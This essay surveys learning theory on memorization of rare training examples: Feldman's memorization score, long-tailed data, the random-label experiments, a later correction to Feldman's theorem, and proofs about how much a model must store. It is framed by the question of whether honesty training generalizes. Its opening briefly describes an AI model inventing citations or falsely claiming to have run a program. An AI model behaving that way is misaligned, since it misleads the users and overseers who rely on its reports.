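# Whether rare cases must be memorized to be learned, and what that implies for training away rare dishonesty

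## What it means to memorize a label, and what a long tail is

Developers try to make a language model honest largely by correcting it with examples. When testers catch the model inventing a citation, or reporting that it ran a program it never ran, the developers train it on better answers to similar situations. An output is dishonest if the model asserts or implies something it has reason to regard as false, or hides what it did. Dishonest outputs come in many kinds, and some are so rare that no tester has seen them, so the list of caught cases is never complete. The question is whether a model corrected for a few kinds of lie also stops telling the kinds nobody caught.

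Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data, includes a precise version of this question, which is whether a learner can get a rare group in a data set right by learning from the rest of the data, or needs an example from that group. Theorists argue that for some data it needs the example. If dishonesty resembled such data, honesty training would require at least one example for every kind of situation in which the behaviour needs correcting. It is far from obvious whether dishonesty does resemble such data.

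### Rare groups in data

The theory developed around classification. A *training set* is a collection of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a *label*, the recorded answer for that input, such as "bird". A learning algorithm uses the training set to produce a model that can label any photograph. The model's *training error* is the share of training examples it labels wrongly, and its *test error* is the share it labels wrongly among new examples from the same source. The *generalization gap* is test error minus training error. A model that mislabels 2 per cent of its training photographs and 15 per cent of new ones has a gap of 13 percentage points.

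A label like "bird" hides a lot of variety. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, the paper behind most of the theory discussed here, points out that bird photographs include many species, from many angles, in close-up, in foliage and against the sky. A *subpopulation* is a group of similar examples that share a label, such as one species photographed from one angle. The groups that matter need not be ones a person would think to name, Feldman adds, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. (The same caution would apply to any list of kinds of lie.)

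A few subpopulations are common and most are rare. The standard model of this pattern is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i: the second group is half as common as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as common. Feldman works with a Zipf distribution over 50,000 groups and a training set of 50,000 examples, which gives roughly these figures:

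| Rank of the group | Share of all data | Expected examples in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 4,390 |
| 100 | 0.088% | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 4.4 |
| 4,400 | 0.002% | 1 |
| 50,000 | 0.00018% | 0.09 |

Some 45,600 groups rank below the 4,400th, and the training set is expected to contain, on average, less than one example of each. Together these groups account for about a fifth of the data. They form a *long tail*, which means many rare subpopulations that jointly make up a substantial share of the data. About 17 per cent of the training examples, some 8,500 photographs, are *singletons*, each the only one from its subpopulation. A new photograph also has about a 17 per cent chance of coming from a group with no examples in the training set.

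Real datasets also have this long-tailed shape. In Feldman's example, the SUN dataset of annotated scenes, a few object classes have many examples and most have few. The same is true within a single class, such as buses or people, where a few of the ways an object can be partly out of view are common and most are rare.

Researchers often use "long tail" for three different things without distinguishing them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates them: whole classes with few examples, unusual but valid examples inside a class, and noise such as wrong labels. Feldman's argument is mainly about the unusual but valid examples. An *atypical example* comes from a subpopulation rare enough to appear about once in the training set but common enough to recur in new data, like the group at rank 4,400 in the table. An *outlier*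 comes from a subpopulation so rare that learning it barely affects accuracy on new data.

### The random-label puzzle

The classical advice was that a learner should be willing to get an odd example wrong. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why. Classical theory bounds the generalization gap by the *capacity* of the set of models the algorithm chooses from, which is roughly how flexibly that set can fit any labels. If capacity is too low, the model misses real patterns and underfits. If it is too high, the model finds patterns in noise and overfits, doing well on the training data and worse on new data. On this view, a well-tuned learner leaves a mislabeled photograph misfitted, because fitting one bad label makes the model more complex without improving its predictions on new data.

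Neural networks can memorize random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels no longer had any relation to the photographs. A network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained with the same settings as for the true labels, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random ones. On new photographs it scored just under 10 per cent, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, but it scored 86 to 89 per cent on new photographs, depending on which standard precautions against overfitting were used.

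The result held in variations of the experiment. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every training label, whatever share was random. Test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as that share increased. So the networks learned whatever signal remained and memorized the noise as well.

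The network fitted the random labels, so its capacity is enormous in practice, not just on paper. If training could reach only fairly simple models, the network would have failed to fit those labels and its training error would have been high. The classical bounds therefore put no useful limit on its gap, even when it trains on the true labels.

This is less of a contradiction than people sometimes claim. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the classical theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test error for low-capacity learners, but do not imply that high-capacity learners must do badly. The theory does not explain why these high-capacity learners do well, and the reason is still disputed. A popular proposal is that training favours the simplest of the many models that fit the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity,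 a property of single models, to accuracy on new data.

Feldman objects that showing why fitting noise does no harm doesn't explain why the most accurate systems so often do it. Their training accuracy is commonly 95 to 100 per cent, while their test accuracy may be only 50 to 80 per cent. In the problems that theorists had used to show that perfect fitting can be harmless, some other algorithm did as well or better without it. Feldman's answer is a theorem that on long-tailed data, a learner must fit the odd examples to come close to the best achievable accuracy. Assylbekov and Takhanov have since found an error in that theorem (*Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*, 2026).

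### The memorization score

To state any such result, Feldman needed a definition of memorizing a label, and knew of no earlier formal one. The idea is to compare models that had a given example in training with models that did not. Write S for the training set, A for the learning algorithm, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th example's input and label. The *memorization score* of that example is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) \;=\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

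where h is a trained model and S^∖i is the training set with the i-th example taken out. The probabilities are over the chance elements of training, such as the network's random starting values, so the score belongs to an algorithm and a training set rather than to any single model.

Suppose a training set includes one photograph of a heron seen from below, labeled "bird". Someone trains ten models on the full set, and nine of them label the heron correctly. They then train ten more without that photograph, and two label it correctly. The memorization score is the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, so the heron's label counts as memorized.

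An ordinary photograph of a sparrow would score near zero, because the algorithm could predict its label from thousands of similar pictures. A cat mislabeled "bird" would score near one if the algorithm fits it, since nothing else in the data suggests that label. An example the algorithm gets wrong whether or not it is in the training data also scores zero. A score is negative when including an example makes the model less likely to reproduce its label, but Feldman does not expect this from most practical algorithms. A high score means that the algorithm fits the label but could not have predicted it from the rest of the data. The heron and the mislabeled cat would both score high, so the score does not show whether a label was worth learning.

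The score has a simple link to the generalization gap. Average it over all n examples in the training set. The first term becomes the model's average accuracy on its own training data, which is one minus the training error. The second becomes the average accuracy of models trained on n − 1 examples, each tested on the one example it did not see. If the examples are independent draws from the same source, the held-out one is as good as new, so this is one minus the test error. Subtract, and the ones cancel:

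$$\text{expected average score} \;=\; \text{expected test error (training on } n-1\text{)} \;-\; \text{expected training error}$$

Lemma 4.2 in Feldman's paper has the right-hand side reversed, as training error minus test error. This must be a slip, since it would make the average score negative whenever a model does better on its training data than on new data. The gap is defined using models trained on all n examples rather than n − 1, but one extra example typically changes test error by a negligible amount.

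The identity lets us convert the error rates from the random-label experiments into average memorization scores. With random labels on CIFAR-10, training error was zero and test error about 90 per cent, so the average score was about 0.9. It was below 1 because a model has a one in ten chance of guessing a random label without training on it. With true labels and no precautions against overfitting, test error was about 14 per cent, and the average score about 0.14. That could mean that the network fully memorized 7,000 of its 50,000 training labels and inferred the rest, or that it partly memorized all of them. Only scores for individual examples can distinguish these possibilities.

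### Other things people call memorization

For language models, "memorization" usually means reproducing a passage from the training data word for word. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists this *exact memorization* separately from *label memorization*, and either can occur without the other. A model may recite a software licence that appears on thousands of web pages, but removing any one copy would change nothing, so each copy scores about zero. An image classifier can memorize the label of the heron photograph without being able to reproduce the image.

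Memorizing also differs from fitting the training set perfectly. If the data are easy enough, a learner can fit every example without memorizing any, because the rest of the set predicts each label. A learner can also memorize heavily without fitting perfectly. The ImageNet network fitted 95 per cent of random labels, and it can have got nearly all of those right only by memorizing them.

The confusion with overfitting is harder to clear up, partly because of the identity above. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of definitions, found several earlier papers that define memorization as the generalization gap. They reject this definition because the gap is an average that cannot identify single memorized examples, and because memorizing some examples improves accuracy on new data. Suppose one model has zero training error and 14 per cent test error, and another has 20 per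 cent of each. The second has no gap and an average memorization score of zero, but it is the worse model. A large gap does show that the algorithm memorized many labels. Calling this "overfitting" in the ordinary sense assumes that memorizing fewer would have lowered the test error, which the gap does not show.

Finally, a network can hold information about an input without needing that example in training to predict its label. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each ImageNet training photograph one of 100,000 tags. They trained a network on the ordinary labels and, alongside it, an extra layer to predict the tags from the network's internal representation. The tags did not influence the network itself, but the layer recovered about 70 per cent of them. The network had therefore kept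 enough detail to tell individual photographs apart.

On a smaller data set, CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues compared how readily the layer recovered each photograph's tag with that photograph's memorization score. The correlation was only 0.08. Noise in the tag measurements probably doesn't explain this, because repeated measurements of the same photographs agreed closely (a correlation of about 0.9). Becker and colleagues attribute the mismatch to near-duplicates. If two photographs resemble each other and nothing else in the set, a network may store both, but both score low because a network trained without one can still learn its label from the other. They therefore interpret Feldman's score as a measure of generalization rather than storage, since it tests whether a network can label an example correctly after training on the rest of the set.

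That seems correct as a description, and it is a drawback of the score for anyone worried about privacy, who needs to know what a model retains. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) proves lower bounds on how much a model must retain. But the property Becker and colleagues object to is useful for the question about uncaught lies, because a developer wants to know whether correcting the other cases would have been enough to get the uncaught one right. The second term of the score measures this for a photograph and its label.

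## The proof that failing to fit rare examples costs accuracy

The memorization score leaves open whether a label was worth learning. Feldman's argument that fitting such labels pays, on average, is about singletons.

### Why fit an example that is probably useless

A singleton, the only training example from its group, may be an atypical example, from a group that makes up about 1/n of the data, where n is the number of training examples. It may also be an outlier, from a group a thousand times rarer. The two cases look the same in the training set, so a learner that does not fit singletons avoids memorizing many useless labels but also misses the useful ones.

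Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two possible labels. Half of the data comes from 500 groups with a frequency of 1/1,000 each, and the other half from 500,000 groups with a frequency of 1/1,000,000 each. A coin flip decides each group's label, so one group's label gives no information about another's. The learner has all of this information except which groups are more common.

A group with a frequency of 1/1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once in 1,000 draws. The rarer groups each have only a 0.1 per cent chance, but there are half a million of them.

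| Groups | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Share of new data from the singletons' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (atypical) | 1/1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| 500,000 (outliers) | 1/1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

So only 184 of some 684 singletons are worth fitting. Yet a learner that guesses on all 684 gets half of that 18.45 per cent of new data wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The best possible learner has an error of 34 per cent, because 68 per cent of new data comes from groups with no training example, where it can only guess. Guessing on singletons as well raises the error to 43 per cent.

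Given the frequencies, the learner could fit the 184 atypical examples, ignore the outliers, and lose only 0.025 points. Without the frequencies, it has to fit all 684 to reach 34 per cent, and about 500 of those labels are useless.

Feldman uses the same mixture to explain why the classical advice goes wrong. An upper bound on test error that assumes nothing about the frequencies must hold even if every singleton is an outlier, in which case fitting the singletons would not reduce test error. Anyone who chose how many labels to memorize by minimizing such a bound would therefore memorize no singletons.

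### The model and the theorem

The general model replaces the two fixed frequencies with a list, π, of N candidate frequencies. A learning problem arises from it in four steps:

1. Each of N groups gets a weight picked at random from the list, independently of the others. Dividing every weight by their total turns them into frequencies that sum to one.
2. The groups get their labels from a separate random draw, from a distribution F over all possible labelings. One group's label may depend on another's, but not on any frequency.
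3. A training set S of n examples comes from independent draws, in which each group turns up in proportion to its frequency.
4. The algorithm A turns S into a model, whose error is the share of new draws it labels wrongly.

For now a group is a single point, so all its examples are identical and all labels are correct. Theorem 2.3 in Feldman's paper is then

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi,F,A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}(\pi,F)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\cdot \mathrm{errn}_S(A,\ell)\Big]$$

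On the left is the algorithm's expected error over all four steps. The term opt is the lowest expected error any algorithm could reach with the same data, so whatever follows it is a floor under the algorithm's *excess error*. The quantity errn_S(A, ℓ) is the number of groups that appear exactly ℓ times in the training set and that the model nevertheless gets wrong. Each such miss has a price, τ_ℓ. For singletons the price is

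$$\tau_1\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where α is the frequency of a group and the averages run over the frequencies a group can have. A group of frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula weights each possible frequency by that probability (the factor n cancels) and takes the average. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared once.

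In the coin-flip example, τ₁ is about 0.00027, or 0.27/n, because a singleton has a 27 per cent chance of coming from a group with a frequency of 1/1,000 and otherwise adds almost nothing to accuracy. Feldman reports that a learner that fits only half of this data set loses more than 13 percentage points of accuracy, which is 500 misses multiplied by 0.00027. A learner that guesses on those 500 examples would lose half as much, since half its guesses would be right.

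Labels and frequencies are drawn separately, so the labels in the training set carry no information about the frequencies. The expected error is therefore a sum over groups, in which each group contributes the chance that the model has its label wrong times its expected frequency given the training set. If a group appears in the training set, a model that fits its label adds nothing to the sum for that group. If a group does not appear, no algorithm can do better than pick the label that the other labels make most probable. The best algorithm therefore fits every group it has seen and picks the most probable label for the rest. For each seen group that another algorithm gets wrong, its expected error rises by that group's expected frequency. The proof fails at its last step, which replaces that expected frequency with τ_ℓ.

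### When the price is high

The accuracy lost by not fitting a rare example, τ₁, depends on how much of the data lies in groups with a frequency near 1/n. Lemma 2.6 shows that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of data in groups with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. In the coin-flip example that share is a half, so the lemma gives a lower bound of 0.1/n. The true value, 0.27/n, is of the same order. This part of the analysis holds up, despite the error discussed next.

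Lemma 2.7 covers the opposite case, in which no group has a frequency near 1/n. In a modified version of the example, the 500,000 very rare groups remain, but 25 groups of frequency 1/50 replace the 500 more common ones. Each of these 25 appears about 20 times and almost never just once. The training set still contains about 500 singletons, half its examples, but all of them are outliers. A learner that guesses on every singleton loses 0.025 percentage points of accuracy.

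So we can't tell from the number of singletons whether memorizing them improves accuracy. A data set that covers the ordinary cases well but also contains many one-off oddities would be full of singletons, and a learner could ignore them all.

In the Zipf distribution, many groups have frequencies near 1/n. In the earlier case, where about 17 per cent of the 50,000 training examples are singletons, Feldman calculates that each singleton a model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its expected error. Together, the singletons' groups then account for about 8 per cent of new data. With ten equally common labels that nothing else in the data predicts, a guess is wrong nine times in ten, so guessing on singletons adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of about 15 per cent. With two labels, it adds 4 points to an optimal error of 8.5 per cent.

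### The error in the proof

The accuracy loss τ_ℓ is a group's expected frequency given only how often that group appeared. A learner also sees how often the other groups appeared, and Assylbekov and Takhanov showed that those counts can affect the expected frequency. The frequencies must sum to one, so evidence about one group is also evidence about the rest.

The original proof assumed that, given one group's frequency, the others behave like fresh draws from the list, rescaled to fill the remaining share. This is false for three groups and the list (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the first group's frequency is 1/2, its weight equals the other two weights combined, so it must have drawn 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The other two groups therefore have equal frequencies, whereas fresh draws could have been 1/4 and 1/2, which would make their frequencies unequal.

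With three training examples, the effect on τ₁ is tiny. The original formula gives 0.3317, while the singleton's true expected frequency is 0.3302 if the sample contains one group once and another twice, and exactly 1/3 if each group appears once. Assylbekov and Takhanov construct a learner that predicts optimally except that it gets the singleton wrong when the sample splits two to one. Its excess error is slightly lower than the theorem allows, so the theorem is false as stated, both for single training sets and on average.

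The discrepancy can be very large in relative terms. In the other construction, each of three groups is either heavy or extremely light, and there are 32 training examples. If we know only that one group appears once, all three groups might still have equal weight, and this possibility keeps that group's expected frequency at 0.024. If we also know that another group accounts for the other 31 examples, equal weights become almost impossible and the expected frequency drops to 0.00002, about 1,200 times lower. The ratio grows exponentially with the number of examples, so reducing τ_ℓ by a fixed factor cannot make the general theorem true.

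But the construction is very unlike ordinary data. The list of weights changes as the sample grows, the samples that cause trouble become less likely, and both the claimed and the true loss of accuracy shrink to zero. The construction refutes the theorem as a statement about all frequency lists and all learners, but leaves open whether it holds for a long-tailed list.

The replacement is an exact equation rather than a bound. For a given training set,

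$$\text{excess error}\;=\;\sum_{x\ \text{seen}} q_x\,e_x\;+\;\sum_{x\ \text{unseen}} q_x\,r_x$$

Here q_x is the expected frequency of group x given the *whole* training set, and e_x is the chance that the model mislabels a group it has seen. For an unseen group, r_x is how far the model's probability of being right falls below that of the best available guess. As in the original proof, when the labels are correct, the best algorithm fits every example, and each miss raises the expected error by the group's expected frequency. The only change is that this frequency now depends on how many groups appeared once, twice and so on.

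The original τ_ℓ is valid for every learner only if the added error from failing to fit a group seen ℓ times is the same whatever the other groups' counts are. Assylbekov and Takhanov give one family where this holds: if the raw weights follow a Gamma distribution with shape a, the added error is always (a + ℓ)/(Na + n). In general, the largest value that depends only on ℓ and is valid for every learner is the minimum added error over all possible patterns of counts. They do not bound that minimum for the Zipf list or any other fixed long-tailed list, so the Zipf conclusions remain unproved for arbitrary learners.

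### Which figures survive

The figures still hold for a learner that guesses on every singleton. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that τ₁ equals the expected total frequency of the singletons' groups divided by the expected number of singletons. Suppose a learner mislabels each singleton with the same probability e, whatever the rest of the sample looks like, and predicts optimally everywhere else. By the corrected equation, its average loss in accuracy is e times the expected total frequency of those groups, which equals e times τ₁ times the expected number of singletons, as in the original theorem. For the Zipf case with ten labels, the loss is 0.9 × 8 per cent, or about 7 points. The 4 points for two labels and the 9 points in the coin-flip example follow in the same way.

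The correction removes the guarantee against a learner that chooses *when* to misfit. The learners in the counterexamples get singletons wrong only in samples where doing so adds less error than average. In the Zipf case, such a learner can reduce its error by at most the difference between the singletons' expected total frequency, given all the counts, and τ₁ times their number. A rough calculation puts that difference at a few tenths of a percentage point on average. The original conclusion is therefore probably right to within that margin, although the calculation doesn't prove it. It is also hard to see why any ordinary learning algorithm would misfit so selectively.

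### Wrong labels

Real data sets contain mislabeled examples, and Feldman extends the theorem to them. The price of not fitting a singleton is then τ₁ multiplied by a *confidence margin*: the probability that the recorded label is right, minus the probability of the most likely alternative, given all the data. If the difference is negative, the margin is zero. (The paper prints this as the minimum of zero and the difference, where it needs the maximum. With the minimum, the margin could never be positive and the result would be empty.)

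So a learner should fit a doubtful label as long as that label is still the most likely to be correct. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels in the ten-label Zipf case are replaced with random ones. The margin on a singleton is then 0.8, and guessing on singletons lowers accuracy by a little under 6 points instead of 7. A learner aiming for the best accuracy must fit singleton labels even though some are wrong, because it can't tell which ones.

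If a training set contains thousands of cats similar to one mislabeled "bird", those examples make the correct label clear, and fitting the wrong one can only reduce accuracy. Feldman's argument for memorizing noise therefore applies only where the data are too sparse to reveal which labels are wrong.

### Examples that never repeat

Two photographs are almost never identical, so a model's answer on a training photograph does not by itself affect its test error. One could overwrite any trained model's answers on the exact training photographs with wrong ones without changing its accuracy on new photographs. Fitting a training example affects test error only if the model's answer on that example is correlated with its answers on the rest of the example's group.

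Feldman makes this an explicit assumption, called *coupling*. Its strength for singletons is a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. The probability that the model's prediction falls in any given set of labels may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ between the training example and a random member of the same group. At λ₁ = 1, the two probabilities are always equal. The extended theorem multiplies the accuracy lost per miss by λ₁.

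That multiplication overstates the loss when a learner misfits an example only some of the time. Suppose a learner answers at random between two labels on the training photograph and is always right on the rest of its group. The definition allows this at λ₁ = 0.5, and the extended theorem implies a loss of a quarter of τ₁, yet the learner loses no accuracy. The definition guarantees only that the error rate on the group is at least e − (1 − λ₁), where e is the error rate on the example. The two bounds differ substantially only when coupling is loose.

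Whether real algorithms are coupled depends on the data as well as the algorithm. The clearest case is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If the members of each group lie closer to one another than to anything outside the group, one training example determines the label the rule gives the rest of its group. For linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, Feldman proves nearly complete coupling when examples from different groups lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The worked case requires roughly n² dimensions. There is no such proof for neural networks, only the observation that their last layer behaves in some respects like both methods.

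### Learners with limited memorization

The definition of the memorization score links fitting a label to memorizing it. By that definition, the chance that a model gets a training example wrong equals the chance that it would have got it wrong without training on it, minus the score. So if the rest of the data does not predict the label, the algorithm has to either memorize it or fail to fit it.

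Suppose an algorithm never reaches a score above some limit γ. Strong regularization can impose such a limit, as can compressing the model. So can differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount. Feldman's Corollary 4.6 then puts the excess error at no less than

$$\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{singleton}} \mathrm{conf}_i\,(u_i-\gamma)\Big]$$

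where conf_i is the confidence margin of example i. The uncertainty u_i is one minus the probability of the most likely label for that example, judged from all the other examples.

With ten equally likely labels that nothing predicts, u is 0.9. An algorithm whose scores cannot exceed 0.5 misfits singletons at least 40 per cent of the time, which in the Zipf case lowers accuracy by 0.4 × 8 per cent, or about 3 points. With two labels, u is 0.5, and the bound gives no loss of accuracy from the same limit, because a coin flip is already right half the time.

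Assylbekov and Takhanov point out that this corollary relies on the faulty figure for the accuracy lost per misfit and needs a separate justification. There is a simple one for the case where all labels are correct and each possible label is equally likely regardless of the others. The limit on memorization then sets the same minimum misfit rate, averaged over the possible labels, for every singleton in every sample. The algorithm cannot reduce its loss of accuracy by concentrating its misfits in samples where they matter less, so the argument for the guessing learner still applies and the 3-point figure holds. With noise or partly predictable labels, the minimum may vary from sample to sample, and this argument no longer works.

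### When other groups predict the label

Li and colleagues list two premises of the theory. The first is that rare groups make up a significant share of the data, 5 to 10 per cent in their example, which can be measured. The second is that an algorithm cannot reliably tell atypical examples from noise or outliers. This is more doubtful, since a corrupted photograph often looks different from a photograph of an unusual bird. But a learner that could tell them apart in the coin-flip example would still have to memorize the 184 atypical labels, and could skip only the 500 useless ones.

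The bound depends far more on the premise that the other groups do not predict a rare group's label. The uncertainty u in the last formula measures this. As u approaches zero, so does the bound. The best learner still fits every example, but it can do so without memorizing any. Suppose the rest of the data predicts singletons' labels with 95 per cent accuracy in the ten-label Zipf case. A learner that memorizes nothing then gets only 5 per cent of that 8 per cent wrong, and loses 0.4 points of accuracy instead of 7.

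Feldman assumes that many labels are hard to predict, without showing this for any real data set. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) appropriately states only that near-optimal prediction on long-tailed data *can* require memorizing rarely seen labels. How hard a label is to predict also depends partly on the learner. There may be a simple pattern that no practical algorithm finds, which makes the labels effectively random for those algorithms. A learner with better features might find the pattern and not need to memorize the labels.

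The premise is safest where generalizing from the other groups gives the wrong answer. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) uses film reviews as an example. A few negative reviews are full of praise, such as one saying that a film starts with great promise but turns out to be a monument of ineptitude. The paper's simplified model has one cluster of positive reviews, a large cluster of negative reviews on one side of it, and a small cluster of negative reviews on the other.

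A linear classifier has one straight boundary, so it gets the small cluster wrong however far apart the clusters are. If that cluster holds a tenth of the negative reviews, the error cannot fall much below 5 per cent. A classifier with room for a third cluster can bring the error close to zero. This is good evidence that a model needs the capacity to treat a rare group separately, but weaker evidence that it needs to memorize single examples, because Bolatov and colleagues build the third cluster's existence and relative position into the better classifier.

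At the other extreme, a rule covers everything that will come up again. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a model in which most training labels follow a fixed rule and the rest are random "facts". The paper tests how well a learner applies the rule to new inputs and, separately, how well it recalls the facts. Regularization strong enough to stop the learner fitting every label can improve its accuracy on new inputs while worsening its recall of the facts.

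This does not contradict the corrected theorem, because a random fact in this model never recurs among the new inputs, which makes it an outlier by design. But it does show that fitting every example can do harm. Fitting a useless label does not reduce accuracy on other examples in Feldman's basic model, whereas here it can make the model apply the rule less accurately. Fitting the facts and learning the rule do not always conflict, though. In a version built on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Farné and colleagues found that deeper networks, which learn their own features, kept the facts and still applied the rule better than methods with fixed features.

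Evidence from ordinary photographs suggests that good features make most labels predictable. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, studied systems that learn in two stages. A network first learns features from the photographs without labels, and then a simple, often linear, classifier learns the labels from those features. One such system they cite, SimCLRv2, reached 79.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.5 per cent for the same kind of network trained on labels throughout.

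Two-stage systems are poor at memorizing labels. When Bansal and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the systems fitted only 15 to 25 per cent of the labels. Guessing would fit 10 per cent, and a network trained end to end can fit them all. Bansal and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a two-stage system can fit corrupted labels. For a fixed share of corrupted labels, the limit shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the complexity of the simple classifier and n is the number of training examples. This holds however complex the features are.

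So a system can lose most of its ability to memorize labels and still come within a point of the usual accuracy, although the two measurements come from different data sets. A loss this small would be surprising if most rare photographs had labels that nothing else predicted. However, overall accuracy can hide larger losses in rare groups, and 0.7 points on ImageNet is about 350 of the 50,000 test photographs. The features may also store a good deal about individual training photographs, even if the system memorizes few of their labels.

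Some groups fall between the two extremes because they are new combinations of familiar parts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* analyses a linear model in which each example combines a few features and many features are rare. The model can learn a feature from a single appearance, and its error then stays small on examples that combine several such features, even if those features never appeared together in training. The model must still memorize in this setting, but it memorizes features rather than combinations.

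In the accompanying experiments, networks had to add three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results was accurate on combinations it had never seen, while one that took in the three images as a single picture did much worse.

The same paper then added characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared exactly once in training. The network that processed images separately could solve new sums containing two of these characters if it had memorized their single examples. It did much worse when regularization was strong enough to prevent that memorization. A thousand such characters form about 500,000 pairs, so a learner that can combine characters could get by with one example of each, while one that can't might need an example of nearly every pair.

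## Proofs about how much must be stored, and how more examples reduce it

The singleton argument is about labels and doesn't establish how much of the example itself a model has to store. After training on one image of a heron seen from below, a model might keep only enough to recognize another and discard background details such as the clouds. Several theorists have asked whether an accurate model must sometimes store those details too, and what changes when the training set has two such images, or a hundred.

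These proofs measure storage by *mutual information*, the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a training example consists of 1,000 coin flips. If someone who inspects the trained model can work out 300 of them and learns nothing about the rest, the model holds 300 bits about that example.

### One example per group

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem in which an accurate learner must store irrelevant details of its training examples. Each example is a string of d zeros and ones, and its label is the group it belongs to. Every group has a sparse set of fixed positions, where all its members have the same values. Each member's values at the remaining positions are random coin flips. The learner does not know which positions are fixed.

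If d = 1,000 and each position has a 17 per cent chance of being fixed, a group has about 170 fixed positions and 830 positions of noise. Two members of the group agree at all 170 fixed positions and, by chance, at about half of the others, for a total of about 585. Two unrelated strings agree at about 500 positions, give or take 16. A learner that has stored one full example can therefore recognize new members of its group by counting the positions where they match it.

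A single example doesn't show which positions are fixed. If the learner knew, it could store only twenty of them, because a string from another group would match all twenty only about once in a million times. Twenty positions picked at random would match a new member of the group in about 11.7 places on average and a string from another group in about 10, so they barely help to tell the two apart. The evidence is spread thinly across the whole string, so a learner that discards much of it loses accuracy.

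The theorem covers n equally common groups and n training examples, so about 37 per cent of the groups appear exactly once. Any learner close to the best achievable accuracy must store on the order of nd bits about its training set, which is a constant fraction of the roughly nd bits the set contains. This count excludes anything the groups' true patterns would reveal, so the model must store noise. An algorithm that limits this information through compression or differential privacy must lose accuracy on this problem.

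The proof technique cannot show that a learner must store more than 72 per cent of the singletons' bits, though Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure is close to 100. For another problem, predicting the next symbol of a string, they prove that a learner approaching the best possible accuracy must store almost all the information about its singletons that the true patterns don't determine.

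The error that Assylbekov and Takhanov found in Feldman's theorem does not affect the case where all groups are equally common, because each group's frequency is then 1/n whatever the counts of the other groups. The extension to unequal frequencies uses the faulty step, so it needs a new justification.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training stores this noise in an extractable form. They generated 500 examples from 500 groups, with the same 1,000 positions and 17 per cent chance, and trained a logistic regression classifier and a small neural network. Both fitted the training set perfectly. On new examples from the singletons' groups, logistic regression was wrong 2.7 per cent of the time and the neural network 6.0 per cent.

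An attacker who could only query the model then tried to reconstruct singletons from their labels. Guessing would recover half the bits. One attack went through the positions in turn and chose the value that made the model more confident in the target label. It recovered essentially every bit from logistic regression and 94 per cent from the network. Another attack took a majority vote over many random strings and recovered almost 98 per cent from the network but only 67 per cent from logistic regression.

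In one training run, the network stored the examples well before it could use them to label new ones. After about 750 of the 2,000 training steps, the attack recovered nearly 90 per cent of the bits, but the network still mislabeled almost all new examples from the same groups. So storing an example is not enough to generalize from it, even in a problem where generalizing requires storing it.

The main weakness is the assumption that groups are unrelated. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images, but expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. They attribute the result to the learner being unable to tell which details of an example are useful and which are irrelevant. Related groups could remove that difficulty. If all 500 groups had the same 170 fixed positions, with different values, the learner could identify those positions from the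 130 or so groups with more than one example, then discard the noise even from its singletons.

### From a little information to a lot

A second example helps a lot in the sparse-pattern problem. The two examples disagree at about 415 of the 830 noise positions, and the learner can discard those. With ten examples, fewer than two noise positions still agree across all of them, so the learner has almost exactly the true pattern. Brown and colleagues note that about log d examples from a group are enough to remove the need for heavy memorization, but their lower bound covers only groups with one example.

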